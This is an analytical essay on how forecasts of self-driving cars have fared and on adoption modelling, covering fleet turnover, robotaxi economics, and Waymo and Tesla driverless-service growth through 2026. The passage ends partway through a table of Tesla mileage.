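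On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a set of predictions with dates attached, and he has graded them in public every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) wrote that he made them because of an "immense amount of hype". Many readers thought him very pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. The grades are his own, and they cover robots and space travel as well as cars.

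Sceptics have also made mistakes. In the same scorecard, Brooks wrote that Tesla was putting on a facade of being operational and was not on a path to becoming a real service. By November 2026, Tesla had a small driverless taxi service in several cities in Texas and Florida.

The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets. The column generalised from one company's failure to the whole technology. The taxis belonged to Cruise, owned by General Motors, and one of them had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. General Motors abandoned Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, but Waymo kept driving in the same city and expanded to others.

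### What people in the industry told McKinsey

The consulting firm McKinsey has surveyed people who work on automated driving three times. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* summarised the answers of 75 executives in 2021, *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* covered a follow-up in the summer of 2023, and *Where to next?* covered the latest survey. In these surveys, "pilot" means a feature that drives the car, not a trial.

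| Survey | Robotaxis at large scale | Level 4 in private cars | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | Highway pilot, 2024 or 2025 | 2026 or later |
| 2023 | 2029 | Urban pilot, 2030 | 2031 |
| 2025 | 2030 | Urban pilot, 2032 | 2032 |

The 2021 respondents were wrong about private cars but closer to right about taxis, and they correctly expected China and the United States to lead.

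The one-year slip for robotaxis between the last two surveys deserves little weight. McKinsey's 2023 article gave the date as "by 2030", but the later article reports that date as 2029, so comparing the original articles shows no change. The sample is also small. Movemnt, a mobility news site, reports that McKinsey questioned 91 decision-makers in January 2025, of whom 43 were in the European Union, 35 in North America and only 13 in Asia. They included engineers, product managers and strategists, and some were from universities. Respondents might also have interpreted the milestone, a global rollout "at a large scale", to mean anything from tens of thousands of cars to millions.

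The respondents' expected waits are more informative than the dates they predicted. In 2023 they expected large-scale robotaxis in six years, and in 2025 they expected them in five. They put level 4 urban driving in private cars seven years away in both 2023 and 2025.

Respondents also lowered their expectations for private cars. In 2023, 52% thought the mass market would move to level 3 or above. In 2025 only 39% did, and 49% expected it to centre by 2035 on "level 2+" cars, which do much of the driving while the owner supervises. This matches the experience of BMW, whose customers would not pay for level 3.

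Earlier surveys of professionals show that forecasts depend heavily on the milestone being predicted. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two from 2014. In one, 217 people at a conference on automated vehicles gave a median of 2030 for the *introduction* of fully automated driving in America. The other asked 3,500 transport professionals in London when level 4 vehicles would be *commonplace* on British roads. Only 10% said 2030, and 30% said never. Steven Shladover, an American pioneer of the field, wrote in 2016 that a vehicle that can drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075, or at best slightly earlier.

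### What the public expected

Between June 2014 and January 2019, Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran 15 online surveys asking members of the public when they expected most cars in their own country to be able to "drive fully automatically". They recruited people through CrowdFlower, a website that paid for small online tasks, and received 18,970 usable answers from 128 countries. The median answer was 2030. Half of the answers were between 2025 and 2050, and fewer than 1% of respondents said "never".

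The best-known finding is that the share of respondents who answered "2020" fell from between 15% and 22% in the surveys from 2014 to 2016 to between 3% and 5% in 2018. This was partly because the date had come closer. In 2014, 2020 was a round number some way off, but by late 2018 anyone could tell from the cars on the road that it was too soon.

The median prediction hardly changed. It was 2035 in three of the later surveys but returned to 2030 in the last. The most optimistic predictions moved later. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents answered 2022 or earlier, and in the last, a quarter answered 2030 or earlier. Among the 5,237 people who gave a year in at least two surveys, 39% moved to a later year and 35% to an earlier one, a modest shift given that several deadlines had passed.

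Over the same period, Venezuelans rose from 2% to 41% of the sample, while the American and Indian shares fell. This shift could have produced a false trend, so the researchers checked each of the three countries separately. The share answering "2020" had dropped in all of them.

A harder problem is that most of the surveys didn't define driving "fully automatically", and the researchers suspect that some respondents had systems like Tesla's Autopilot in mind. People who had heard of Autopilot or of Google's car gave earlier dates. As a check, the researchers put the question to 38 students and staff at a technical university in Delft, whose median answer was 2040, compared with 2028 among Dutch respondents online. The Delft group is tiny, but the difference suggests that people who know more engineering expect a longer wait.

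The public's median prediction can no longer come true in a country that replaces about 6% of its cars a year. Even if every car sold there from the start of 2027 were driverless, they would make up less than a quarter of the fleet by the end of 2030. Electronic stability control, the precedent Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, spread even more slowly. The system, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, went on sale in 1995 and was not in most registered American vehicles until 2015.

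### Ninety per cent of all driving

At a transport conference in Tel Aviv in May 2026, Musk predicted that in five years, "and certainly 10 years from now", AI would probably drive 90% of all distance, and that driving one's own car would be "quite a niche thing". In 2013 he had used the same figure, but only for the miles that a Tesla drives. Davies reported the speech for Euronews in *Is Elon Musk's driverless future timeline realistic?* and argued that the prediction was unlikely to come true.

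Her case rests on statements made before the speech. Ali Kani, who runs chipmaker Nvidia's automotive business, had told Euronews in January that the main obstacle would be unexpected situations the systems had not encountered before. The World Economic Forum (2025) predicted that widespread adoption would "remain slow", and Davies cites its estimate that only 4% of new cars will have full autonomy in 2035. She also mentions Tesla's recall of more than 200,000 cars over their rear-view camera images, which has little bearing on how soon a car can drive itself.

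The rate at which cars are replaced is a better test of Musk's claim. Even if every new car were driverless from today, only 30% of cars would be driverless after five years and 60% after ten, at the same rate of replacement. New cars cover more miles than old ones, but not enough for driverless cars to cover 90% of all miles in five years, and probably not in ten.

Car production does not rule out Musk's forecast, because driverless taxis could in principle cover most of the miles driven. In the hypothetical country of 100 million cars, 15 million busy taxis, equal to only two and a half years' car sales, would cover 900 billion of the trillion miles driven each year. The forecast would still require software that works almost everywhere, and tens of millions of households would have to stop driving cars they have already paid for. A manufacturer could also make existing cars driverless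 with a software update, as Tesla plans to do with its own, but most cars on the road have neither the sensors nor the computer needed.

In early 2025, Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, was asked about nearly the same measure, when robotaxis would do more of America's driving than humans. Strangecosmos quotes him as saying that he would love to tell his grandchildren that people once drove by hand, but did not know whether it would happen in his lifetime. Both men work for companies that run driverless taxis, and Waymo's service has been running longer.

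### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team from 2017 to 2022, explained the slow progress of self-driving cars as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by strangecosmos. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures and, in his experience, takes the same amount of work.

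Demonstrations mislead people because a serious mistake may not show up in a single ride. Karpathy had a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 and thought the product was close. But a system that makes a serious mistake on one drive in ten will still complete nine demonstrations out of ten perfectly, and a taxi company needs a much lower failure rate than that.

Karpathy guessed that his team had gained two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles and must improve to once every million. That thousandfold improvement is three nines, which would take five to seven and a half years at the same pace. He gave his count very loosely and did not say whether it referred to miles, trips or manoeuvres, so the example only illustrates the argument.

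The argument is less pessimistic than it sounds, because if each nine takes the same amount of work, making a car ten times more reliable never gets harder, and a company that doubles its effort might halve the time. But the amount of work may not stay constant, because rarer failures take more driving to find. To collect 100 examples of a failure that happens once in 1,000 miles, a fleet must drive 100,000 miles. For a failure that happens once in a million miles, it must drive 100 million, which a large commercial fleet can do but a small test fleet could not. Vanhoucke says that Waymo encounters things every week or month that a human driver might see once in a lifetime.

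Karpathy also argued that Waymo has few cars because they are not yet economical, and that people in remote centres do more than passengers suppose. "We haven't actually removed the person," he said, only moved them out of sight. This part of his case is much weaker, because he told Patel that he did not know the specifics of Waymo and was "just making stuff up" when he suggested that its cars avoid areas with poor signal. He also thinks that Tesla, his former employer, has the more scalable approach, and he was judging progress against a demanding standard, a world in which people need no driving licence.

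### Why the dates slipped

Karpathy's nines explain part of the delay, since developers who judged by demonstrations underestimated how many rare situations remained. A rare situation can also affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. Occasional requests are harmless, but hundreds of cars sent them within the same few hours. According to Waymo's statement, which Brooks quotes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions.

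Cost is the second reason. In 2023 McKinsey's respondents estimated that a robotaxi would need more than $5 billion of investment before its first commercial launch, about double the 2021 figure. Several companies stopped funding their own self-driving projects. Uber sold its unit in 2021, Lyft sold its own to Toyota, and Apple closed its project. In McKinsey's first two surveys about 60% of respondents called regulation the biggest bottleneck, but by 2025 respondents put high costs first. McKinsey takes this as a sign that the industry is moving from development to deployment, though it could equally mean that companies had underestimated the costs.

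Promising an early date can also attract investors, engineers and customers, and the penalty for missing it has been small. Investors sued Tesla in 2023 over Musk's statements about its timetable, but a judge dismissed the suit in September 2024, accepting that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. In McKinsey's 2021 survey, respondents from start-ups gave earlier dates than those from established firms. This may be because start-ups have to raise money, though they also attract people who are already optimistic.

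Forecasters also leave terms undefined, which lets them claim success or put off admitting failure. Brooks points out that "self driving car" originally meant a car that a family could own and send anywhere without a driver, but now means a driverless taxi. Nearly all the forecasts of the 2010s failed under the original meaning, but several were only a few years early under the current one.

### Whether past slippage predicts more

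The size of the error in these forecasts depends heavily on who made them, so doubling every new date would not be a reliable correction. Brin said five years, and driverless rides took about eight. Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have driverless taxis the next year, but it took about seven years, without the million cars he had predicted. The forecast from JD Power's insiders needed hardly any correction. An adjustment that fits Brin's forecast would be far too small for Musk's and would make the insiders' forecast less accurate.

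Most of the missed dates before 2020 depended on whether a car could do without a driver, which Waymo has shown is possible in the areas it serves. How quickly a working taxi service spreads depends more on the cost of each car, the number of remote staff, permits and demand. Nissan's failure to build a driverless car by 2020 is poor evidence about any of those factors.

The record of earlier predictions is still relevant to forecasts about private cars that drive themselves. Nobody has achieved this yet, and McKinsey's respondents thought it was as far away in 2025 as they had in 2023. The record is also relevant to level 5, which nobody has reached either. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in 2025 that he tends to avoid predicting when level 5 will come. Musk's 90% prediction depends on software that works nearly everywhere, so his earlier missed predictions are directly relevant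 to it. They would not be directly relevant to a forecast that Waymo will open in another ten cities.

Driverless services can also close after they launch. Investors had valued Cruise at $30 billion, and in 2023 it had about 400 cars in San Francisco. General Motors suspended Cruise's operations late that year and ended the taxi business a year later. Brooks thinks that the American effort now depends on Waymo and on Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and that whether either makes a profit will depend on how often their cars need human help. Tesla's progress since January suggests that it belongs on his list too, but it also has to pay for human help.

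## What models of adoption imply

A forecaster who builds a model has to write down assumptions about when driverless cars will go on sale, what they will cost, who will buy them and how long the old cars will last. The resulting date can be as wrong as any of Musk's deadlines, but readers can change one assumption and see how far the date moves. Most of these models estimate what share of new cars will be driverless and then work out how quickly new cars replace old ones. This method suits privately owned cars but works badly for taxis, which cover far more miles per car.

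### Extrapolating from earlier car technologies

Litman bases his forecast, last updated in April 2026, on how slowly earlier inventions spread through the car market. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years, from the 1940s to the 1990s, to reach nearly all new American cars. Airbags took 25 years and became universal only because federal law required them. Hybrids, which went on sale in 1997 and cost about $5,000 extra, made up only 2% to 3% of sales between 2010 and 2020. Driverless cars are more complicated and expensive than any of these, so he expects them to take longer.

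His cost estimates point the same way. He expects self-driving equipment to add several thousand dollars to the price of a car, plus hundreds of dollars a year for maintenance, software and maps. With everything included, a private driverless car would cost $0.80 to $1.20 a mile, falling eventually to between $0.60 and $1.00. He assumes that level 5 cars go on sale in the late 2020s, and projects these shares:

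| Decade | New sales | Cars on the road | Miles travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–4% |
| 2040s | 20–40% | 10–20% | 10–30% |
| 2050s | 40–60% | 20–40% | 30–50% |
| 2060s | 80–100% | 40–60% | 50–80% |

These ranges are slightly more cautious than his headline prediction that self-driving vehicles will make up half of new sales by 2045, a share later described as "as much as half".

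The forecast depends heavily on which precedents he picks. Airbags and hybrids changed how a car protects its occupants or burns fuel, but neither removed the need for a paid driver. Some of his inputs are also outdated. He still puts electric cars, the precedent a more optimistic forecaster would choose, at about 1% of vehicle sales, which has not been true for years.

### Estimating what people will buy

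Consultants instead estimate the share of new sales from the factors that determine it. In *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the World Economic Forum and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated how willing people would be to trust and pay for the cars, and then how soon technology, regulation and supporting businesses would let companies supply them. From this they estimated that 4% of new personal cars sold in 2035 would have at least some level 4 features, the figure Davies cited against Musk.

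The 4% falls within Litman's range of 2% to 5% for the 2030s, but it includes cars that drive themselves only on highways and need their owner to drive everywhere else. Litman's figure covers only cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

The Forum and BCG also changed their assumptions one at a time. Assuming a technical breakthrough raised the 2035 figure from 4% to 7.5%, the largest gain from any single change. Assuming restrictive regulation after serious crashes lowered it the most, to 0.5%. Adding up all five favourable changes gives 12.5%, but this may understate their combined effect, since cheap equipment and permissive rules would probably reinforce each other.

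BCG was more optimistic ten years earlier. In January 2015, Fortune's *12 million driverless cars to be on the road by 2035* reported one of its forecasts, and Autocar Professional's *Autonomous vehicles to constitute almost 25% of global market by 2035* gave BCG's forecast for "fully autonomous" cars as 9.8% of the 2035 market. The firm has since cut that share by more than half, so its forecast was too optimistic in the 2010s even though it was based on a model.

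S&P Global Mobility, which sells data to the car industry, made a similar forecast in *Autonomous Vehicle Reality Check* (2023). The company expected fewer than 6% of light vehicles sold in 2035 to have any level 4 function, including automated parking, and no level 5 cars before then. Its analysts had studied carmakers' plans, regulations and costs, and interviewed people across the supply chain. Carmakers consistently told them that they did not believe enough private buyers would pay the extra five figures for level 4, but that a taxi company might.

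The reason is that taxis drive farther than private cars, which spreads the cost of the equipment over more miles. Suppose the equipment costs $10,000 and lasts five years. It adds about 3 cents a mile for a taxi that drives 60,000 miles a year, compared with about 17 cents for a private car that drives 11,500. The private owner also has no driver's wages to save.

S&P Global Mobility nevertheless expected companies to buy fewer than 800,000 robotaxis worldwide in 2035. A newer forecast, Counterpoint Research's *Global Robotaxi L4 Vehicle Sales Market to Reach $54 Billion by 2035* (2026), puts 2035 sales at 1.3 million. Expectations for robotaxis have probably risen since 2023, though the two firms may also define the market differently.

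### From new sales to cars on the road

Three quantities link sales to the cars already on the road. Let *r* be yearly sales divided by the number of cars on the road, *p* the driverless share of those sales, and *S* the driverless share of all cars. New cars add *rp* to the driverless share each year. The cars that they replace subtract *rS*, if owners scrap driverless and ordinary cars at the same rate. So:

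next year's *S* = *S* + *r*(*p* − *S*)

According to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), Americans had 289 million light vehicles on the road and registered just over 16 million new ones in 2024. That makes *r* about 0.055.

If every new car is driverless from tomorrow, *p* is 1, and *S* is 5.5% after one year and 10.7% after two. The human-driven share shrinks by 5.5% of itself each year, so after *t* years it is 0.945 to the power *t*, which falls below one half after a little over 12 years.

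Twelve years is somewhat too long, because the formula applies the same scrapping rate to year-old driverless cars as to 20-year-old cars. If owners scrapped only human-driven cars, *S* would rise by 5.5 percentage points a year and pass one half in about nine years. The real figure would be between nine and twelve years.

No forecaster expects *p* to jump to 1. A more realistic path might start at the Forum's 4% in 2035, climb in a straight line to Litman's 50% in 2045, and continue at that pace until every new car is driverless in 2056. (This is generous in treating the Forum's highway-only cars as driverless.) Starting from no driverless private cars before 2035, the formula gives:

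| Year | Driverless share of sales | Driverless share of cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 2040 | 27% | 5% |
| 2045 | 50% | 14% |
| 2050 | 73% | 26% |
| 2055 | 96% | 41% |
| 2058 | 100% | 50% |

Under Litman's sales forecast, half of all cars would be driverless in 2058, or in 2054 if owners scrap only human-driven ones. Litman's own date is 2060, so his allowance for turnover is about right. Anyone who thinks 2060 is too late would therefore need to dispute his sales forecast.

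The driverless share of miles would grow faster than the driverless share of cars, because people drive new cars more. Litman cites figures showing that cars travel about 15,000 miles in their first year and 5,000 in their fifteenth, and that cars over ten years old make up half of all cars but a fifth of the mileage. If every new car sold were driverless, about four-fifths of miles would therefore be automated after ten years. The data are from 2012 or earlier, and the average age of American cars has risen since, so the share would now be somewhat lower.

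### Why taxis change the answer

A taxi company can automate a lot of driving without replacing many cars. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026) estimates that all vehicles, including trucks, drove 3.337 trillion miles on American roads in the 12 months to June 2026. A tenth of that is 334 billion miles. If each robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year, about 5.6 million of them could drive those miles, which is less than 2% of the country's light vehicles.

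The figure of 60,000 miles a year per taxi is a little higher than Waymo's cars were averaging in October 2025, which was about 1,000 miles a week, or 52,000 a year. At that rate, replacing the same tenth of driving would take 6.4 million taxis. Mileage per taxi could also fall as the service grows. Commuters mostly travel at the same two times of day, so a company that served them all would have many cars idle at midday. Taxis also drive some miles empty between passengers, which adds to traffic without replacing anyone's driving.

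Taxi mileage can also grow much faster than 5.5 points a year, since it starts from almost nothing. Suppose driverless taxis in America now cover 0.2 billion miles a year, about twice Waymo's rate in October 2025. Reaching 334 billion miles a year would take about a 1,670-fold increase, or 10.7 doublings. The table counts from the end of 2026.

| Time to double | Years to reach 10% of miles | Date |
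|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.4 | 2032 |
| 1 year | 10.7 | 2037 |
| 18 months | 16 | 2043 |
| 2 years | 21 | 2048 |
| 3 years | 32 | 2059 |

The starting figure matters much less than the growth rate. If the true starting figure were 0.4 billion miles, companies would need one fewer doubling, which would bring the date forward by a year if mileage doubled yearly. If mileage doubled every two years instead of every year, the date would move back by more than a decade. Nobody can know today which row will apply, because a growth rate measured over two or three years is weak evidence of growth over the next ten.

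Companies would also find it harder to supply enough cars for the fleet to keep doubling every year. America's fleet would have to reach 1.7 million robotaxis by the end of 2035, with half of them added that year. Those 850,000 cars would exceed S&P's 2023 forecast for the whole world, though not Counterpoint's. In the last year before the 10% mark, companies would have to add 2.8 million, equal to about one in six of the new vehicles Americans now register each year.

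BCG's *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger et al., 2026) forecasts slower growth, with between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis worldwide by 2035 and about 350,000 in the United States in its base scenario. At 60,000 miles each a year, the American cars would drive 21 billion miles annually, or 0.6% of the national total. To reach that level by the end of 2035, mileage would have to double about every 16 months.

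The caution comes from their account of how a service expands, in which a company needs up to two years and $15 million to $30 million to open in a new American city, and then adds only 250 to 300 cars a year there. Each city's fleet grows by about the same number of cars each year, so national mileage can keep doubling only if companies open in ever more cities or add cars faster in each.

An operator that adds 300 cars a year in a city would have 3,000 there after ten years. Reaching even the low estimate of 700,000 taxis would take more than 230 fleets of that size, but the Forum and BCG expect large services in just 40 to 80 cities. The low estimate is therefore too high unless about three companies run such fleets in each of 80 cities, or expansion speeds up, as Hagenmaier and colleagues think it will.

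### Which delays better software could shorten

Some of these delays come from software that is not yet good enough, and faster progress in AI could shorten them directly. AI can help with rare situations by simulating ones that no test car has met. Developers map each city in detail before driving there, and software that didn't need these maps would remove much of the work of opening in a new place. The Forum and BCG name such software as a possible breakthrough. Automated tools could also reduce the staff time that validation takes.

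But a launch has several parts, and it can't happen until the slowest is finished. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that getting permission to run without a safety driver takes about two years, and that building depots, chargers and parking in America takes up to two years. Mapping, fleet testing and the final launch take 6 to 18 months.

Suppose a company starts work on its permit, depot and mapping at the same time, and mapping takes 18 months. Even if AI made mapping instantaneous, the opening date would not change, because the company would still be waiting for its permit and depot. If mapping could begin only after the other two were finished, the same improvement would cut the wait from 42 months to 24. The consultants think companies can do some of the work in parallel, so the time saved in a real city would fall between zero and 18 months. Cheaper launches would still help, because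 a company could afford to start on more cities at a time.

Factory output also responds slowly to better software, because a carmaker has to order equipment, sign up suppliers and hire workers before it can build hundreds of thousands of extra cars. Better software doesn't make existing cars wear out sooner, either.

The turnover formula leaves out Tesla's plan to make its existing cars driverless with a software update, but the update would have only a small effect at first. Even if all 1.7 million of Tesla's FSD customers lived in America and got it on the same day, *S* would rise by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as if a tenth of one year's new cars were driverless.

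Better software cannot speed up the collection of crash evidence much either. A fleet the size of Waymo's in October 2025 covers about 100 million miles a year, however good its software is. Simulation can expose faults before release, but regulators who want to know how often crashes happen on real streets have to wait until the cars have driven enough miles. Better software shortens that wait only indirectly, by leading companies and cities to put more cars on the road.

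Legal approval is usually faster in China than in Europe or North America, which suggests that politics sets much of the delay. A government could shorten the delay without any advance in AI, and one bad crash could lengthen it, however capable the software is. BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles* adds that Chinese sales could rise faster than forecast if companies there accepted liability for crashes on a large scale, which is a decision more for their lawyers and insurers than for their engineers.

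### If people give up their cars early

The turnover formula assumes that people keep their cars until the cars wear out and then buy another. Cheap driverless rides could make that assumption wrong, because people can take a robotaxi without replacing their car. Something similar happened with navigation, one of Litman's own precedents. Carmakers sold it as an expensive built-in option for decades, and then drivers of old cars got it from free phone apps.

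How many people would give up their cars for driverless taxis depends mostly on the fare. Litman puts the running cost of an ordinary car at about 20 cents a mile. Suppose owning one costs another $4,000 a year in depreciation, insurance and parking. Giving it up saves money for anyone who drives fewer miles a year than $4,000 divided by the difference between the taxi fare per mile and 20 cents.

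| Taxi fare per mile | Giving up the car saves money below |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | 13,300 miles a year |
| $0.75 | 7,300 miles a year |
| $1.00 | 5,000 miles a year |
| $1.29 | 3,700 miles a year |

American vehicles average about 11,500 miles a year. If driverless taxis cost 50 cents a mile, the bottom of Litman's range, a typical owner would save money by using them instead of owning a car. At the $1.29 a mile (80 cents a kilometre) that Hagenmaier and colleagues expect by 2035, only people who drive very little would save money. Litman puts the threshold for saving money at about 6,000 miles a year.

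Optimists have assumed far lower fares. Litman cites a 2017 forecast of less than 10 cents a mile, which would be below the running costs of a car someone already owns and would give most people a reason to stop driving almost at once. He objects that such estimates leave out cleaning, vandalism, profit, empty miles and road charges. Cleaning alone could add $0.33 to $2.00 a trip if it costs $5 to $10 and a taxi needs it every 5 to 15 trips. His objection is convincing because Hagenmaier and colleagues report operating costs above $8 a kilometre in some markets today.

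Old cars are also cheap to keep, which slows turnover. An owner whose car has little value left to lose might pay only $1,500 a year in fixed costs. At a fare of 50 cents a mile, he would save money by giving up the car only if he drove less than 5,000 miles a year. If he sells it, somebody else may drive it, so the number of human-driven cars falls only when cheap rides lower used-car prices enough for owners to scrap the worst ones.

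Households can change how they travel without giving up car ownership, though. A family might keep one car instead of two, or leave its only car at home on weekdays, so driverless vehicles' share of miles would rise long before their share of cars did. Driverless taxis could reach a tenth of American miles without serving rural areas, since that would be about 15% of the miles driven on urban roads.

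Hagenmaier and colleagues expect robotaxis to replace 55% to 85% of existing taxi and ride-hailing trips in wealthy cities once the services mature, but private cars to remain the usual choice for journeys with several stops, such as taking children to school on the way to work. Only 30% to 35% of the Americans and Europeans they surveyed were willing to use a robotaxi today. They think the private car will stay dominant where parking is cheap and driving into the city centre costs nothing extra.

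## How fast driverless services are growing

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, and for two years its announcements showed how fast the service was growing. It was selling about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and more than 250,000 a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). World Journal's *Waymo預估：年底付費搭乘次數可望逾百萬* put the figure at about 400,000 in February 2026, and Waymo announced 500,000 in March. Waymo then stopped updating the figure, and in December Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) still gave "more than 500,000".

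Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides every week by the end of 2026, far more than it provides now.

### Whether Waymo has slowed down

Percentage growth had slowed before the announcements stopped. Weekly rides grew fivefold between May 2024 and May 2025, doubling about every five months, but the next doubling took ten months. Absolute growth did not slow, with weekly rides rising by 200,000 in the first twelve months and by 250,000 in the next ten.

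Waymo also publishes a running total of the miles its cars have driven with nobody behind the wheel. The total was 96 million miles at the end of June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 127 million three months later, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The December figure comes from Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026), and the two 2026 figures come from Waymo (2026) and Waymo's safety page.

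| Quarter | Total at the end, in millions of miles | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 127 | 31 |
| October–December 2025 | 170.7 | 44 |
| January–March 2026 | just over 220 | about 49 |
| April–June 2026 | 271.3 | about 51 |

Waymo's quarterly mileage grew by about 41%, then 13%, then 4%. Growth across the whole service may have slowed less than this, because the totals cover only five metropolitan areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), and most of Waymo's recent openings have been elsewhere. Waymo also added Atlanta only in the January–March release, presumably with its earlier miles included, which would inflate that quarter's total and make growth in the next quarter look slower.

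The missing cities can explain only part of the slowdown. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduced Bloomberg's breakdown of Waymo's fleet at the start of September, in which the five areas had about 3,100 of at least 3,800 cars. Even if cars everywhere else drove nothing before April and a fifth of Waymo's miles from April on, total mileage would have grown by only a little over a quarter between the first two quarters of 2026, well below the 41% growth of the previous autumn.

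California's Public Utilities Commission requires operators to report their rides, which provides a count that doesn't depend on Waymo's publicity. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the filing for July to September 2026. September was Waymo's busiest month in the state, at about 357,000 rides a week, which was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. July and August were weak, and rides for the whole quarter were 3% below the previous quarter.

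The same filing shows that miles can mislead as a measure of demand. Waymo's California mileage rose 18% in the quarter its rides fell, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Based on those percentages, about 4.4 million of the 5.1 million extra miles were empty. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new territory, or distributed them poorly after a pause in freeway service.

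Based on the filing, Waymo was giving roughly 640,000 rides a week nationwide if its cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, which had about 2,100 of its 3,800 cars in September. Cars in cities where service had just begun were probably less busy. Herger's estimate is far higher, at 4 million rides a month, or over 900,000 a week, but it is based on 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone, which is more than the whole state averaged in July and August. If the 1.4 million was really a statewide number, his method gives about 580,000 a week.

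So the company's published figure is out of date, and growth has slowed. The service doubled in the ten months to March, when it reached 500,000, but grew by only about a fifth over the next six months, to perhaps 600,000 in September. Waymo will almost certainly miss the one-million target.

### More cities, more cars and no freeways

Waymo kept opening in new cities during 2026, even as its growth in rides slowed. It had a couple of markets in May 2024 and ten cities by early 2026. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and by October most outlets said 15. (Waymo itself spoke of 13 operating areas in November, so some outlets are probably counting neighbouring cities separately.)

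Services start small in new cities, though. In Bloomberg's breakdown, San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars covering over 330 square miles, while Tampa had a few dozen covering 50. Denver is the only city on that list with truly snowy winters, and this winter is its first with paying passengers.

Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to about 4,000 in October 2026. Ramirez, in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, relayed claims from unnamed sources that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The first target is hard to believe because Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

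Waymo's Texas fleet may be growing. The state's register of driverless cars listed 1,321 Waymo vehicles in mid-November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). In September, Bloomberg found about 500 in Waymo's four Texan cities. Either Waymo more than doubled its Texas service in eleven weeks, or it registers cars long before they carry passengers. Teslarati cautions that a registered car isn't necessarily in use.

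Waymo opened freeways to passengers in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), but has since suspended freeway rides twice. The first suspension began in May 2026 and ended in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, having offered them in five of its 13 areas (Scripps News, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

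The ban will probably reduce Waymo's ridership. During the summer pause, California's weekly total fell 13%, from about 330,000 rides in April to about 288,000 in July and August, though some of the drop may have been seasonal. The same drop from September's level would leave about 310,000. Airport trips are most at risk. Koopman, in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), called them "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock".

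Waymo runs services in the United States but still has only plans abroad. It plans to expand to London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* gives target dates of 2027 for Madrid and 2028 for Toronto. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the usual first step, in which specialists drive the cars manually to map the streets. Mapping in a city such as Madrid is little guide to when residents will be able to book rides there.

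### Tesla, with and without a monitor

Tesla's Robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each. By mid-December it had 31 cars there, compared with Musk's year-end goal of 500, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* (2025). Rides without an employee aboard began in January 2026. Dallas and Houston followed in April, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa after that. Tesla also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but those still have a safety monitor, so they don't count as driverless.

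Tesla's safety report gives miles rather than rides, so its totals can't be compared directly with Waymo's half a million rides a week. The first two totals below come from Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), and the last two from Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). All four exclude trips with a monitor.

| Date in 2026 | Total miles with no employee aboard | Average per week since the previous date |
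|---|---|---|
| Late July | 380,000 | |
| 3 September | 1 million | about 100,000 |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | about 330,000 |
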